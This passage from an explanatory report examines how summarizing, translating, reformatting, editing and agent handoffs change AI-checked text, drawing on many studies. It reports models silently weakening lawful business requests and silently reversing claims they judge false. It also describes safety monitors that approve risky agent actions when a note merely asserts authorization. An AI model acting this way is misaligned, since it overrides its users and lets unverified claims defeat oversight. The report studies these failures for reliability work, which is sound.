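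The BBC complained to Apple in December. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, urged Apple to withdraw the feature, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024). More false alerts appeared under the BBC's logo, including one that said Luke Littler had won the world darts final before it took place, according to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025). Apple first responded in January 2025, promising an update to make the role of AI clearer. After more criticism, it turned off summaries for news and entertainment apps and put those for other apps in italics, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

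The programmer Simon Willison (2024) understood that a model of about 3 billion parameters wrote these summaries on the phone itself. That is very small, so the case is little evidence of how often a large model would make the same mistakes. But a better model would not have changed the BBC's position. Apple's software produced the final wording after the BBC sent the alert, so the BBC's editors had no chance to see it, even though the notification carried the BBC's name.

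*The Washington Post*, by contrast, used AI on its own articles. In December 2025 it released personalized podcasts in its app, with AI hosts presenting the paper's journalism. The newsroom had edited the articles but not the scripts that the AI made from them. Tani (2025) reported in the Semafor article *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* that within 48 hours staff had noticed invented quotations, misattributed quotations, and a source's opinion presented as the paper's own position. The paper's head of standards told colleagues that the errors were "frustrating for all of us".

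The *Post* had known about the risk. Three days later, *'Iterate through'* (Tani, 2025) reported that the company had tested the scripts in three rounds before the release, and that between 68% and 84% of them had failed. Testers were judging whether a script was publishable and had instructions to fail it when in doubt, so these figures are not error rates. The internal review concluded that small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much. The product team still recommended releasing the tool with a label warning that it could make errors, and the *Post* defended this as normal for a beta product. According to OPB's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025), the app also advised listeners to check the podcast against its source material. This leaves the final check to listeners, who would have to read the articles themselves, which defeats the purpose of the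 podcast.

### When a summary removes an error

Summarizing can also make a text safer, because a summary contains fewer claims and may drop one that should never have passed the check. Summaries sometimes narrow a claim, too. When Claude 2 summarized 200 abstracts in response to Peters and Chin-Yee's plain request, 13 became narrower and 10 became broader. Other models mostly erred toward broader claims. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of 100 abstracts and narrowed 3.

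Models may also omit or reverse a claim that they treat as false or harmful. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of reports on supposed large studies. The reports in each pair differed only in their central claim. In one report it agreed with what models generally treat as true, and in the other it conflicted with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the claim faithfully in 99% of the agreeing documents but only 66.7% of the conflicting ones. When the conflicting claim concerned safety or social bias, it often declined to write a summary, which withholds the claim from the reader but is easy to notice. A version of Tulu-3 70B, an open model, silently reversed such claims in 46.9% of cases.

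If a report claims that a vitamin cures measles and its summary says the vitamin does not, the summary is safer for readers to follow but misreports its source. It would do better than the report on a safety check but fail a grounding check. The change would seriously damage an article about health misinformation, where readers need to know what the false claim was.

Even for grounding alone, the risk can move in either direction. Let q be the share of approved texts that contain an unsupported claim the check missed. Let r be the share of those that the summary repairs, and a the share of sound texts to which the summary adds an unsupported claim. After summarizing, the share of texts with an unsupported claim is

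q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a,

which is lower than q only if a is less than qr / (1 − q). Suppose the summarizer repairs two-thirds of the faulty texts. If the check let through faults in 30% of the texts, summarizing reduces the total as long as it spoils fewer than about 29% of the sound ones. If the check let through only 3%, the limit falls to about 2%, and the lowest hallucination rate on the 2025 FaithJudge list was three times that. The better the check, the fewer errors remain for a summary to remove, and the more likely it is that summarizing will do more harm than good.

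## What changes when approved text is translated?

A translation, unlike a summary, should keep everything in the original. A faithful translation and its original entail each other, so a missing claim is always an error. A perfectly faithful translation would preserve grounding but not properties that depend on exact wording. For example, a list of banned English words would match little in a Spanish text. Translations are also harder to inspect than summaries, because nearly every word changes and the people who approved the original may not read the new language.

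### Negations, numbers and units

A translation that loses a negation can turn a warning into a recommendation, but current models rarely make this error in simple sentences. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, tested six open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 100 short negative sentences from each of four languages. Every model kept the negation in at least 96 of the sentences from each of English, French and Vietnamese, and in 89 to 97 of those from Chinese. These figures probably understate the models' accuracy, because the automatic count did not recognize words of opposite meaning, such as "unclear" for "not clear". Such words accounted for about 90% of the apparent failures the researchers inspected in a similar set. On longer sentences, the models preserved negative statements slightly less often than affirmative ones.

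The medicine service's Spanish error would have passed this test. Nguyen and colleagues checked only whether the main clause was still negative, and "El ensayo no encontró hemorragias" is still negative even though it has lost the word "increase". For their longer sentences, they also left out negations that might apply to different parts of the sentence in different languages. That makes sense in a study of how models represent negation, but it excludes some of the cases that translators are most likely to get wrong.

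Numbers cause more trouble, partly because the same digits can mean different things in two languages. In English, 123.456 is slightly more than 123, but a German reader takes the point as a thousands separator and reads a number a thousand times larger. Kaye (2026) uses this example in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* and tests five models small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Each translated number earned one point for the correct value and one for the correct format. With a plain request, the best model scored 92.2% into German and 87.9% into English, while the lowest score was 22.0%.

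Adding the formatting rules to the prompt helped a little, raising the average across numbers, dates and times from 50.3% to 53.3%. Correcting the values afterwards with a conventional program lowered it to 26.9%. By Kaye's account, *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found later correction to be the best remedy, but there a language model made the corrections. That paper studied Chinese and English, which group large numbers differently. Chinese has units for ten thousand and a hundred million, so a translator has to regroup the digits as well as replace the words. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, got up to 20% of such numbers wrong.

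A translation can also keep a number and change its unit. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, examined test questions that the commercial service DeepL had translated from English into other European languages. In a Slovenian arithmetic problem, feet had become metres, which made the calculation invalid. In a Danish science question, a shorter stopping distance had become a shorter stopping time. Because these questions were used to test language models, the researchers could measure the damage. Translation errors were associated with a drop of about 6 to 8 percentage points in the models' accuracy, after allowing for flaws in the English questions and for whether the model could answer the English version.

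Differences in grammar can cause a translation to name the wrong person. Japanese often omits the subject of a sentence, but English normally requires one. If a Japanese report mentions two doctors and then includes the sentence "misread the scan" with no subject, the English translator has to decide who misread it. A translator who guesses wrong can accuse the wrong doctor in a fluent sentence.

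### Invented sentences

Language models sometimes add text that has no counterpart in the original. Some additions are easy to detect. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) counts output in the wrong language and explanatory remarks placed around a translation, both of which a simple program can flag. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) describes harder cases, in which the added text is fluent and partly related to the source. Omissions can be just as hard to notice. *M²PO* (2025), which proposes a training method for translation models, notes that fluent writing hides both additions and omissions, and finds that automatic quality scores are uncertain when a translation covers only part of its source.

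The risk depends heavily on the language. *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025) tested five models on translation between Bangla and Sylheti, a related language spoken in Bangladesh and north-east India. With standard prompts, annotators typically found invented or inconsistent content in 15% to 17% of the translations. A prompt with guidance on Sylheti reduced this to about 13%.

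*Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports much worse results for Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages with little written material online. When models translated medical conversations from these languages into English, the output was often entirely invented. Some of it was racist, sexist or violent, and some contained misinformation. A safety check on the English text might catch an insult, but it would miss a plausible symptom that the patient never mentioned, because detecting that error requires comparing the translation with the original.

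Models are usually worse at writing a rare language than at reading it. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) evaluates translations of Bible passages from English into 1,560 languages. Existing models produced translations of near-random quality beyond their best 300 to 400 languages. The group's own models extended the range to about 1,200, though automatic scores can't establish that all of those translations are good enough to use. A service that lets readers choose any language may therefore deliver text almost unrelated to the text its checks approved.

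### Added toxicity

Added toxicity is offensive content that appears in a translation but not in its source. It can make a safety verdict on the source wrong for the translation, even though nobody wrote anything offensive. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) measured it with about 472,000 English sentences, most of them generated from templates (for example, "I am a disabled parent."). They translated the sentences into 164 languages with NLLB, a translation model from Meta, and searched the translations for offensive terms using a word list for each language. The English originals contained no listed terms.

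The share of translations with added toxicity ranged from 0% to 5% across languages. The upper limit partly reflects the method, because the researchers excluded languages above 5%, assuming their word lists were faulty. All but 13 languages were below 1%. The highest rates tended to occur in low-resource languages, which have little translated text available for training. But a language's average translation quality did not predict its rate of added toxicity, so a team can't use a good quality score as evidence of safety.

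Some insults were mistranslations, as when the English word "gangly" became a Catalan term of abuse. Others matched nothing in the English. The French version of "I love being chubby", for example, gained a vulgar noun. According to native speakers, 29 of the 49 sentences that the word lists flagged in Simplified Chinese were harmless, compared with only 45 of 4,802 in Basque.

In 2023, the first author of the 2022 study and three other researchers introduced MinTox, a method for removing added toxicity during translation. Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2023), in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, describe these steps:

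1. Translate the input in the usual way.
2. Test the translation for offensive words. If it contains none, deliver it.
3. If it contains any, test the input. If the input is offensive too, deliver the translation unchanged.
4. If the input is clean, translate it again with the offending words excluded, and deliver the new version.

Testing the input keeps MinTox from censoring a faithful translation, since an accurate translation of an insult should be insulting. MinTox saves work by testing the input only when the output has failed. It excludes words while the model is writing. The model builds a sentence piece by piece, keeping several candidate versions as it goes, and MinTox discards any candidate that would produce a banned expression.

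The method removed roughly 25% to 95% of added toxicity, depending on the kind of output and the subject matter. It worked best on written translations, where it removed more than 80%. For spoken translations it removed at most about half. The speech system first writes a translation, which MinTox filters, and two further stages then turn the text into sound. Neither of those stages excludes offensive words, so the filter has a check-use gap of its own. (Part of the difference may come from the measurement, which relied on automatic transcripts of the speech.)

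The written output has a gap as well, because MinTox delivers the second translation without testing it. In a manual review of Catalan translations, the number with genuine insults fell from 231 to 21. Eighteen of those 21 contained the same word, which the model had assembled from different fragments than the ones MinTox had banned. Another test would have caught it. Sometimes the model used an insult that was missing from the word list, which a repeated test would also have missed.

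Removing offensive wording from a translation can still leave a mistranslation. The sentence "I'm not a mute girl" was first translated into Russian as a statement that the speaker was not stupid. MinTox changed this to a statement that she was not deaf. The new sentence is inoffensive and would pass a safety check, but its meaning still differs from the source.

Recent measurements are lower. Alastruey and colleagues tested four systems, including the general-purpose language model Gemma 3, on 207 languages and flagged fewer than 1.5% of translations for added toxicity. They caution that their test sentences may not be the kind that provoke it, and they used a different detector, so the figures can't be used to measure how much translation has improved since 2022. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that models with safety training may also refuse to translate harmful or toxic text. If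 an approved guide for teachers quotes the abuse that pupils send one another, its readers might receive a refusal instead of the guide.

### AI translations on Wikipedia

The Open Knowledge Association (OKA) is a non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with language models. Its workflow requires a person to review each draft before publication. In early 2026, Wikipedia's volunteer editors restricted OKA's translators after finding errors in published articles.

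According to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*, a draft about the French La Bourdonnaye family cited a specific page of a book for the family's origins. The editor Ilyas Lebleu looked up the page and found that it did not mention the family. Lebleu then checked the first few translations on a list, to avoid picking only bad cases, and found swapped sources and new, unsourced sentences. An article on the 1879 French Senate election had gained paragraphs that cited unrelated material. These errors are particularly damaging on Wikipedia because readers expect citations to let them verify claims, so a false citation makes an unsupported sentence look verified.

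The editors allowed OKA's work to continue, but decided that a translator who received four valid warnings within six months for content that failed verification would be blocked after another failure. Editors could then delete that translator's contributions unless someone took responsibility for them.

OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, gave the association's side in *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), a post on Wikimedia's Diff site. He acknowledged that some citations were fabricated and that some translators clearly had not read their own output. In the most serious case, he wrote, a translator had added content that was not in the original, with an irrelevant citation. He regarded this as a bad editorial decision that the AI draft had made easier to miss. He also argued that the problems were rare, since people had flagged well under 1% of OKA's 10,000 articles. That figure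 counts only reported problems, so it depends on how many articles people had checked.

The post also reports OKA's late-2025 evaluation, which covered 119 articles, 10 language pairs and 1,068 hours of work. It compared the AI drafts with the published articles and found that translators had changed 27% of the AI-generated text. Of their corrections, 74% dealt with problems the AI had introduced. The other 26% fixed weaknesses in the original article, so translation with careful review can improve a text.

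The post adds that 5–6% of the errors changed the meaning of the original. It does not give the number of errors, so this figure can't be converted into a rate per article. Multiplying it by the 27% would not work either, because the 27% is a share of the text, not of the errors.

OKA's evaluation recorded only what translators corrected before publication, so its figures are compatible with the complaints of Wikipedia's editors, who found errors the translators had missed. Working conditions may affect how many errors translators miss. 404 Media found an OKA job advertisement offering $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, with an expected output of 5 to 20 articles a week. Zimmermann replied that OKA paid by the hour and set no fixed quota, and that unusually high output had in retrospect been a warning sign.

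After the dispute, OKA told translators to include a sentence only if they had personally checked that its cited sources supported it. This goes further than comparing the translation with the original, because a faithful translation would carry over any bad citation in the original. OKA also began testing a second language model that compares each translation with the original, to supplement human review.

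### Back-translation as a test

Back-translation means translating a text back into its original language and comparing the result with the original. It lets the people who approved an English answer examine its Spanish version without knowing Spanish. It would catch the medicine service's mistake, since "found no bleeding" differs visibly from "found no increase in bleeding".

Back-translation can hide other errors. The table shows three of these beside the error already described. The number comes from Kaye, the French answer from Thellmann and colleagues, and the Russian sentence and its English translation from Costa-jussà and colleagues. The other back-translations are plausible illustrations.

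| Original | What the translation means to its reader | Back-translation | Is the error visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The trial found no increase in bleeding." | Spanish: nobody in the trial bled | "The trial found no bleeding." | Yes |
| "The sample weighed 123.456 g." | German: it weighed more than 123 kilograms | "The sample weighed 123.456 g." | No |
| "Wrong", as a moral judgment | French "Faux": factually false | "Wrong" | No |
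| "I'm not a mute girl." | Russian: I'm not a stupid girl | "I'm not a dumb girl." | Easy to miss, because "dumb" can also mean mute |

In the German example, the translator copies the digits without adapting them, and the back-translator makes the same mistake in reverse, so the English sentence returns unchanged. In the French and Russian examples, an English word with two meanings conceals the change. Using a different model for back-translation should help with shared errors such as copying digits, but it can't remove the ambiguity of "wrong".

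Back-translation also raises false alarms when it garbles a correct translation. Suppose a service translates 1,000 sentences and gets 20 wrong, and back-translation exposes 14 of these errors and hides the other 6. If it also garbles 3% of the 980 correct translations, it produces about 29 false alarms, so about two-thirds of the sentences it flags were translated correctly. Someone who reads both languages then has to separate the real errors from the false alarms.

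A team might run its usual English grounding check on the back-translation instead of comparing texts by eye. The verdict would then apply to a text the reader never receives. A pass is evidence about the Spanish text only to the extent that the back-translation is faithful to it.

Comparing the translation directly with the original avoids the extra step, but models can miss errors this way too. Thellmann and colleagues asked professional translators to mark the errors in 225 translated test items and gave the same items to several automatic systems. The best system, GPT-5.2, found 44% of the passages the translators had marked. Some of the misses reflect disagreement about where an error begins and ends or what counts as an error. Another option is to check the translated text for safety in its own language, though guard models do not work equally well in every language.

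A conventional program can check numbers by reading the original by English conventions and the translation by German ones, then comparing the values. If 123.456 appeared in both texts, the program would flag a mismatch that back-translation would miss. If it only reports mismatches for someone else to correct, it also avoids the kind of damage that automatic correction did in Kaye's experiment.

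## What changes when approved text is reformatted, edited or repaired?

Formatting is supposed to change how a text looks without changing what it means. Rule-based programs sometimes fail at this, but they fail the same way every time, so a developer can find and fix the fault. A language model formats a text by writing every word again, and it can change any of them.

### Formatting by a fixed program

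Many language models write in Markdown, a notation that italicizes text between two asterisks. Suppose an approved answer uses asterisks as multiplication signs: `Take 2*5 mg in the morning and 1*5 mg at night`. A standard Markdown renderer treats the asterisks as italics markers and removes them, so the patient sees "Take 25 mg in the morning and 15 mg at night", partly in italics, instead of the intended doses of 10 mg and 5 mg.

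Other routine steps can also change the meaning of approved text. NFKC, a Unicode normalization form that replaces special characters with plainer ones, turns "10⁵ cells" into "105 cells". A program that shortens text for a notification may cut "You can take ibuprofen with this medicine only if your doctor agrees" to "You can take ibuprofen with this medicine". A template such as "Your next dose is {dose} mg" can pass every check before another program fills in the number. If the patient's record stores doses in micrograms, a dose of 500 micrograms becomes 500 mg.

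The remedy for all of these problems is to format the text first, then check the words as the reader will see them. A grounding check that received "25 mg" could compare it with the source, but a check on the Markdown version receives only the correct sum.

A related problem can occur when a program called a sanitizer removes unsafe content from untrusted HTML. The sanitizer parses the HTML into a tree of elements, deletes any that are not allowed, and writes the tree out as text. The browser then parses that text into its own tree, which can differ from the sanitizer's. For example, an HTML parser ignores a line break directly after the tag that opens a block of preformatted text, so a block that should start with an empty line loses it when the block is written out and parsed again. Losing a line is harmless, but in other cases the browser can treat text that the sanitizer considered plain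 as active code. A safer design gives the browser the cleaned tree itself so that nothing parses the text a second time, just as using a file descriptor avoids looking up a pathname twice.

### Repeated editing by a language model

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that measures how much of a document survives repeated editing. It has 310 test environments across 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), five to ten editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks don't require.

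Each task pairs an instruction with another that reverses it. In one accounting environment, the first instruction splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, and the second merges the files in date order. Each instruction is given in a new session, so the model can't look back at the original. A perfect model would still end up with the original ledger, so experts don't need to write a correct answer for each task.

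Each field has its own scoring program. The one for recipes extracts the ingredients, steps and tips from the final document and compares them with those in the original. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply.

The main experiment put 19 models through ten round trips, or 20 interactions. The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, lost about 25% of the content on average. Across all 19, the average loss was 50%. Python code was the exception, and 17 models preserved it almost perfectly. A model counted as ready for a field if it scored at least 98% after 20 interactions, and Gemini met that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields.

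Little of this loss came from models ignoring their instructions. A language model judged 12,409 editing steps and rated 93.8% of them as at least partial attempts at the task. A few bad round trips, each lowering a document's score by at least 10 points, accounted for more than 80% of the total loss for every model. In the two Claude models, about a quarter of the loss came from missing content, and most of the rest came from content that was present but wrong. A document with wrong content may keep its original length, so a reader who skims it has little reason to suspect damage.

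A second model may also miss changes to the text. Laban and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 to rate how closely reconstructed documents matched their originals. Among pairs of similar length, its ratings correlated at only 0.47 with the field-specific scores. Model judges also tended to rate damaged documents too highly because they still looked like the originals. A pipeline that uses a general-purpose model to check whether formatting changed anything probably has the same weakness.

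The models in this experiment date from March 2026 or earlier, and their successors may do much better. GPT-4o kept 14.7% of the content after 20 interactions, while GPT 5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, kept 71.5%. The 25% figure therefore describes the best models of early 2026 and is not an error rate for current ones.

### Does the damage compound as predicted?

DELEGATE-52 provides data to test pᵏ, the formula for chains of independent stages. If a model keeps a share p of the content after one round trip, the formula predicts it will keep p¹⁰ after ten. The table compares that prediction with the measured scores.

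| Model | Score after 1 round trip | Predicted after 10 | Measured after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 |

The formula is accurate at first. For Gemini, it predicts 93.7 after two round trips, and the measured score was 93.5. After that, the documents lost content more slowly than predicted. When the researchers extended the experiment to 50 round trips, GPT 5.4 scored just under 60, although the formula predicts about 5.

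One probable reason is that some documents are much harder to edit than others. Suppose a model preserves half of its documents perfectly and keeps 93.6% of the content of the other half in each round trip. Its average after one trip is 96.8%, the same as Gemini's. After ten trips, the easy documents are still intact and the hard ones retain about 52%, so the average is 76% instead of the 72% it would be if every document degraded at the same rate.

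Laban and colleagues expect that ten different tasks would have done more damage than their main experiment recorded, since most environments had fewer than ten tasks and the later round trips reused earlier ones. They base this on a smaller experiment in which GPT 5.4 kept 87.1% of the content when it repeated one task ten times, but only 66.9% when the tasks varied. A pipeline that summarizes, translates and then formats a text is closer to the varied case, since no stage repeats another.

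The formula gives the chance that a text keeps a property, whereas these scores measure how much content remains. A fairer comparison uses the share of documents that never lost 10 or more points in a single round trip. For Gemini, that share was 93.5% after one trip, which predicts 51% after ten, but the measured share was 61.9%. For GPT 5.4, the predicted share was 22% and the measured share was 44.8%. Errors cluster here too, so assuming they are independent makes the predictions too pessimistic.

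A short test doesn't reliably predict later results. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip but ended nearly 16 points apart, so a team choosing between them on a single edit could not have foreseen the gap.

### From ten round trips to one formatting step

A service that formats each answer once will do far less damage than ten round trips, but the benchmark can't show exactly how much less. Each round trip contains two edits, and the score doesn't separate the damage done by each. If both did equal damage, GPT 5.4 would keep about 97% of the content per edit (√0.943). That estimate may be too high, because a model can do an edit badly in a way that is easy to reverse. The models carried out only part of the instruction in about one step in six.

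The test documents were also longer than most chatbot answers, and length makes a large difference. In a test on five fields, GPT 5.4 kept 97.3% of documents of about 1,000 tokens after one round trip and 91.4% after ten. For documents of about 10,000 tokens, the figures were 90.1% and 59.9%. Many of the tasks involved reorganizing a whole document, which was harder for GPT 5.2 than making local changes. Putting a short answer into bullet points should be easier than these tasks.

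But a small loss can matter more in a short answer. The medicine service's summary dropped an age limit that would make up only 2% of a 200-word answer.

An average can also hide a failure in one important part. *A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap* (2026) tested the conversion of legislation into XML, which labels each part of a document with tags. The models reproduced the text and structure well in the first of three setups, but citations stayed poor until the researchers used a full pipeline of agents. A lawyer who saw only the text score would not know the citations were unreliable.

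Telling a model to preserve the content may not be enough, because models sometimes substitute their own judgment. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 lawful and clear business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or altered the request in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models together. These rates don't apply directly to formatting, because drafting leaves a model more freedom. But if a model softens negotiated terms while drafting a contract, a team should test whether it also does so while moving approved terms into a new template.

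### Editing only the part that needs to change

A model that changes only one line of a file can't damage the rest. Laban and colleagues tested whether tools would help by letting four GPT models read files, write files and run code. With the tools, the models scored about 6 points lower on average after 20 interactions. GPT 5.4, the strongest of the four, fell from 71.5 to 68.3.

In the Hacker News thread *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, Simon Willison objected that the study's tools still encouraged the model to read and rewrite whole files. Modern coding agents have commands that replace one string or insert one passage, which he considered essential. He acknowledged that a model could have made such replacements by running code. GPT 5.4 used code for 45% of its edits, but GPT 4.1 for only 10%.

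Microsoft Research replied to the wider discussion in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026). It described DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and agreed that production systems differ from its simplified tools and can limit the damage with verification and specialized software. It did not withdraw the main finding, and reported a loss of roughly 19–34% over 20 interactions for strong models. The tool experiment therefore shows that access to files and code is not enough, but it leaves open how well a carefully designed editor would do.

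*Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) compared several ways of making a requested change to a file in YAML, a common plain-text format for software settings. When the models rewrote the whole file, Claude Sonnet 5 got it right 97.6% of the time and the smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash only 2.4%, because Gemini rearranged the entire file. When the models instead wrote a diff, a list of lines to remove and add, a strict program could apply at most 2% of the diffs correctly, and a more tolerant one could apply them wrongly without warning.

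In the method that succeeded every time, the model named the field to change and its new value, and a fixed program edited only that part of the file. This guarantees that the rest of the file stays the same, though the model can still choose the wrong value. The method suits configuration files better than prose, where changing "the patient" to "the patients" may require changing a verb and a pronoun elsewhere.

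*PatchWrite* (2026) applies a similar method to scientific manuscripts drafted by AI. The model proposes a small edit, a program tests whether the manuscript is still valid, and if the test fails, the system restores the last good version. The test is mechanical and relies on tools such as the typesetting program pdflatex, so the method protects only the properties that the test covers. It catches a broken formula or a missing bracket, but it can miss the loss of the word "not" because the manuscript will still typeset.

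Small edits also reduce the risk of a race. *RevGuard* (2026) describes an agent asked to change a paper's title. While the agent works, a co-author revises a section of the same file. The agent then saves its older copy with the new title, erasing the co-author's revision. The paper compiles and has the right title, so neither an automatic test nor the requester is likely to notice. RevGuard ties the agent's permission to edit to a specific version of the document and uses fixed checks to decide whether the system may save the result.

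### Checks that change the text

Some checks repair a text instead of rejecting it. ColdFusion, Adobe's platform for web applications, lets developers add "guardrails" that run before and after a call to a language model. According to Adobe's *Guardrails for AI ethics and safety*, a guardrail can return `successWith`, which means that the message passed but the guardrail modified it. ColdFusion then sends the modified message to the remaining guardrails and on to the model or the user.

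Guardrails run in order, so when one modifies the text, those that ran earlier have approved a different version. Suppose a developer at a company that sells cleaner puts a check for harmful advice first and a guardrail that replaces competitors' names second. If an answer warns "Do not use BrandX with bleach" and the second guardrail replaces "BrandX" with "other products", the answer now implies that the company's own cleaner is safe to use with bleach. The check for harmful advice misses this because it ran before the replacement.

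A repair can also fix only part of a problem. Adobe provides sample code for a guardrail that removes credit card numbers before a message reaches the model. The code searches for one brand's number pattern at a time and stops after the first pattern that matches. If a message contains a Visa number and a MasterCard number, the guardrail can remove the Visa number and return `successWith` while the MasterCard number remains. Running the guardrail again on its output would find the MasterCard number.

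Correcting unsupported claims raises a different problem, because sentences depend on one another. An invented draft might read, "The trial enrolled 200 adults. Forty of them were over 75. They all received 2 mg." According to the source, 30 patients were over 75, and only those 30 received 2 mg. A grounding check finds the wrong number, and an automatic correction deletes the second sentence. The draft now reads, "The trial enrolled 200 adults. They all received 2 mg." "They" now refers to all 200 patients, so the correction has introduced a false claim about the dose, even though both remaining sentences passed the check in their original context.

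### Removing names and restoring them

Organizations that use an outside company's model often remove personal details before sending it text. A hospital might replace "Anna Nowak" with "[PERSON_1]", ask the model to draft a letter, and then put the real name back. If the draft is checked while it still contains placeholders, the verdict does not automatically apply to the finished letter.

A privacy check that looks for real names passes the draft, which contains only placeholders, and fails the finished letter, which contains a name on purpose. Neither result helps decide whether to send the letter. Once real names replace the placeholders, the check must determine whether this recipient may see those particular names, which requires the recipient's identity.

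Restoration can also go wrong in ordinary ways. If the model writes "Person 1" instead of "[PERSON_1]", a program that searches for the exact placeholder will not find it. If the model swaps two placeholders, the hospital may send one patient's diagnosis under another patient's name. Counting the placeholders can detect a missing one but not a swap, which leaves the count unchanged. Finding a swap requires comparing each claim with the source, either before restoration with the same placeholders in both texts or afterwards with the real names in both.

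Inserting the stored form of a name can also make a letter ungrammatical. In Polish, for example, "Anna" becomes "Annie" in a sentence such as "I gave it to Anna". A developer might ask a model to fix the grammar after the names are restored, but that model could change anything in the letter. If the model belongs to an outside company, the hospital would also be sending that company the names it had removed.

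### Putting the steps in order

One repair can safely follow another if it preserves the property the first established. Sometimes neither order works. Suppose a message must include a 40-character warning and fit within 160 characters. Shortening the message after adding the warning may cut the warning off, while adding the warning after shortening may make the message too long. A single repair can meet both requirements by shortening the rest of the message to 120 characters and then adding the warning.

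For the hospital's letter, a sound order would be:

1. Replace the patient's name and other personal details with placeholders.
2. Let the outside model draft the letter and correct any unsupported claims.
3. Restore the real details with a program on the hospital's own computers.
4. Normalize the characters, fill in any remaining values, and lay out the letter as the patient will see it.
5. Run every check on the finished letter, also on the hospital's computers.
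6. Send the letter that passed, without further changes.

The checks in step 5 must only pass or fail the letter. If the letter fails, the pipeline can return to step 2 for another draft, but the new letter has to go through all the later steps, including checks that the previous letter passed. Earlier checks are still useful for catching bad drafts with less work, but their results can't replace those in step 5.

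The same principle applies to systems that combine filtering with correction. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki et al., 2025) describes such a module for a family of Polish language models, which were also tested in an assistant for public services. The module combines symbolic filters with trained classifiers to detect factual, ethical and safety problems. A correction that fixes a factual error could introduce a safety problem, or the reverse, so a corrected answer from a module of this kind should pass through both the filters and the classifiers before release.

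Repeated correction needs a limit because each new attempt is another chance for a faulty answer to pass an imperfect check. Suppose a model can't answer a question correctly and the check catches 90% of its faulty answers, independently each time. If the pipeline keeps trying until an answer passes, the chance that it delivers a faulty one within five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. After one or two failures, it is safer to send the case to a person or deliver a fixed, pre-approved message.

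## What is lost when one agent hands its work to another?

So far, the reader at the end of the pipeline has usually been a person. But an AI agent, a language model that works through a task in steps and can use tools such as email, often writes for another agent or for itself in a later session. This is called a handoff. The receiving agent may never see the original documents, in which case it must rely on the note alone to judge how far to trust a claim and what it is allowed to do with that claim.

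Suppose the medicine service has one agent that reads research and another that writes articles. The first agent leaves a note about a new trial. The table shows what the note should contain.

| Part of the note | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "The 5 mg dose lowered blood pressure in the Oslo trial." | The writer has nothing to report |
| Source | "This comes from a conference abstract." | The writer can't look it up |
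| Verification status | "Nobody has compared it with the full trial report." | The writer assumes that somebody has |
| Rule | "Do not publish it before 1 June." | The article appears too early |

If a memory program shortens the note to its first sentence, it keeps the claim word for word and drops everything else. A check against the full note would pass the short version, because the full note makes the same claim.

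An entailment check should detect a lost status only if the status was in the same sentence as the claim, as in "An unchecked abstract reports that the dose lowered blood pressure." A status or rule in a separate sentence can be lost undetected, like the alcohol warning in the earlier example.

### When "unverified" disappears

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured how much the status matters to a model that has to act on a note. Eleven models served as safety monitors, which approve or refuse an action that another agent proposes. Hu wrote 40 risky actions that are acceptable only with permission, such as giving a contractor temporary access to an analytics dashboard. Each monitor saw each action under four conditions:

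- *No claim*: the note does not mention authorization.
- *Marked unverified*: "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized."
- *Unmarked*: "This action is authorized."
- *Marked verified*: "VERIFIED: this action is authorized."

The table gives approval rates, in percent, for six of the monitors. For models that ran locally, the rate is the average probability they assigned to approving. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, it is the share of attempts that ended in approval, with five attempts per action.

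| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Unmarked | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3 | 5.2 | 60.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1 | 8.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5 | 6.0 | 98.5 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0 | 48.0 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 100 |
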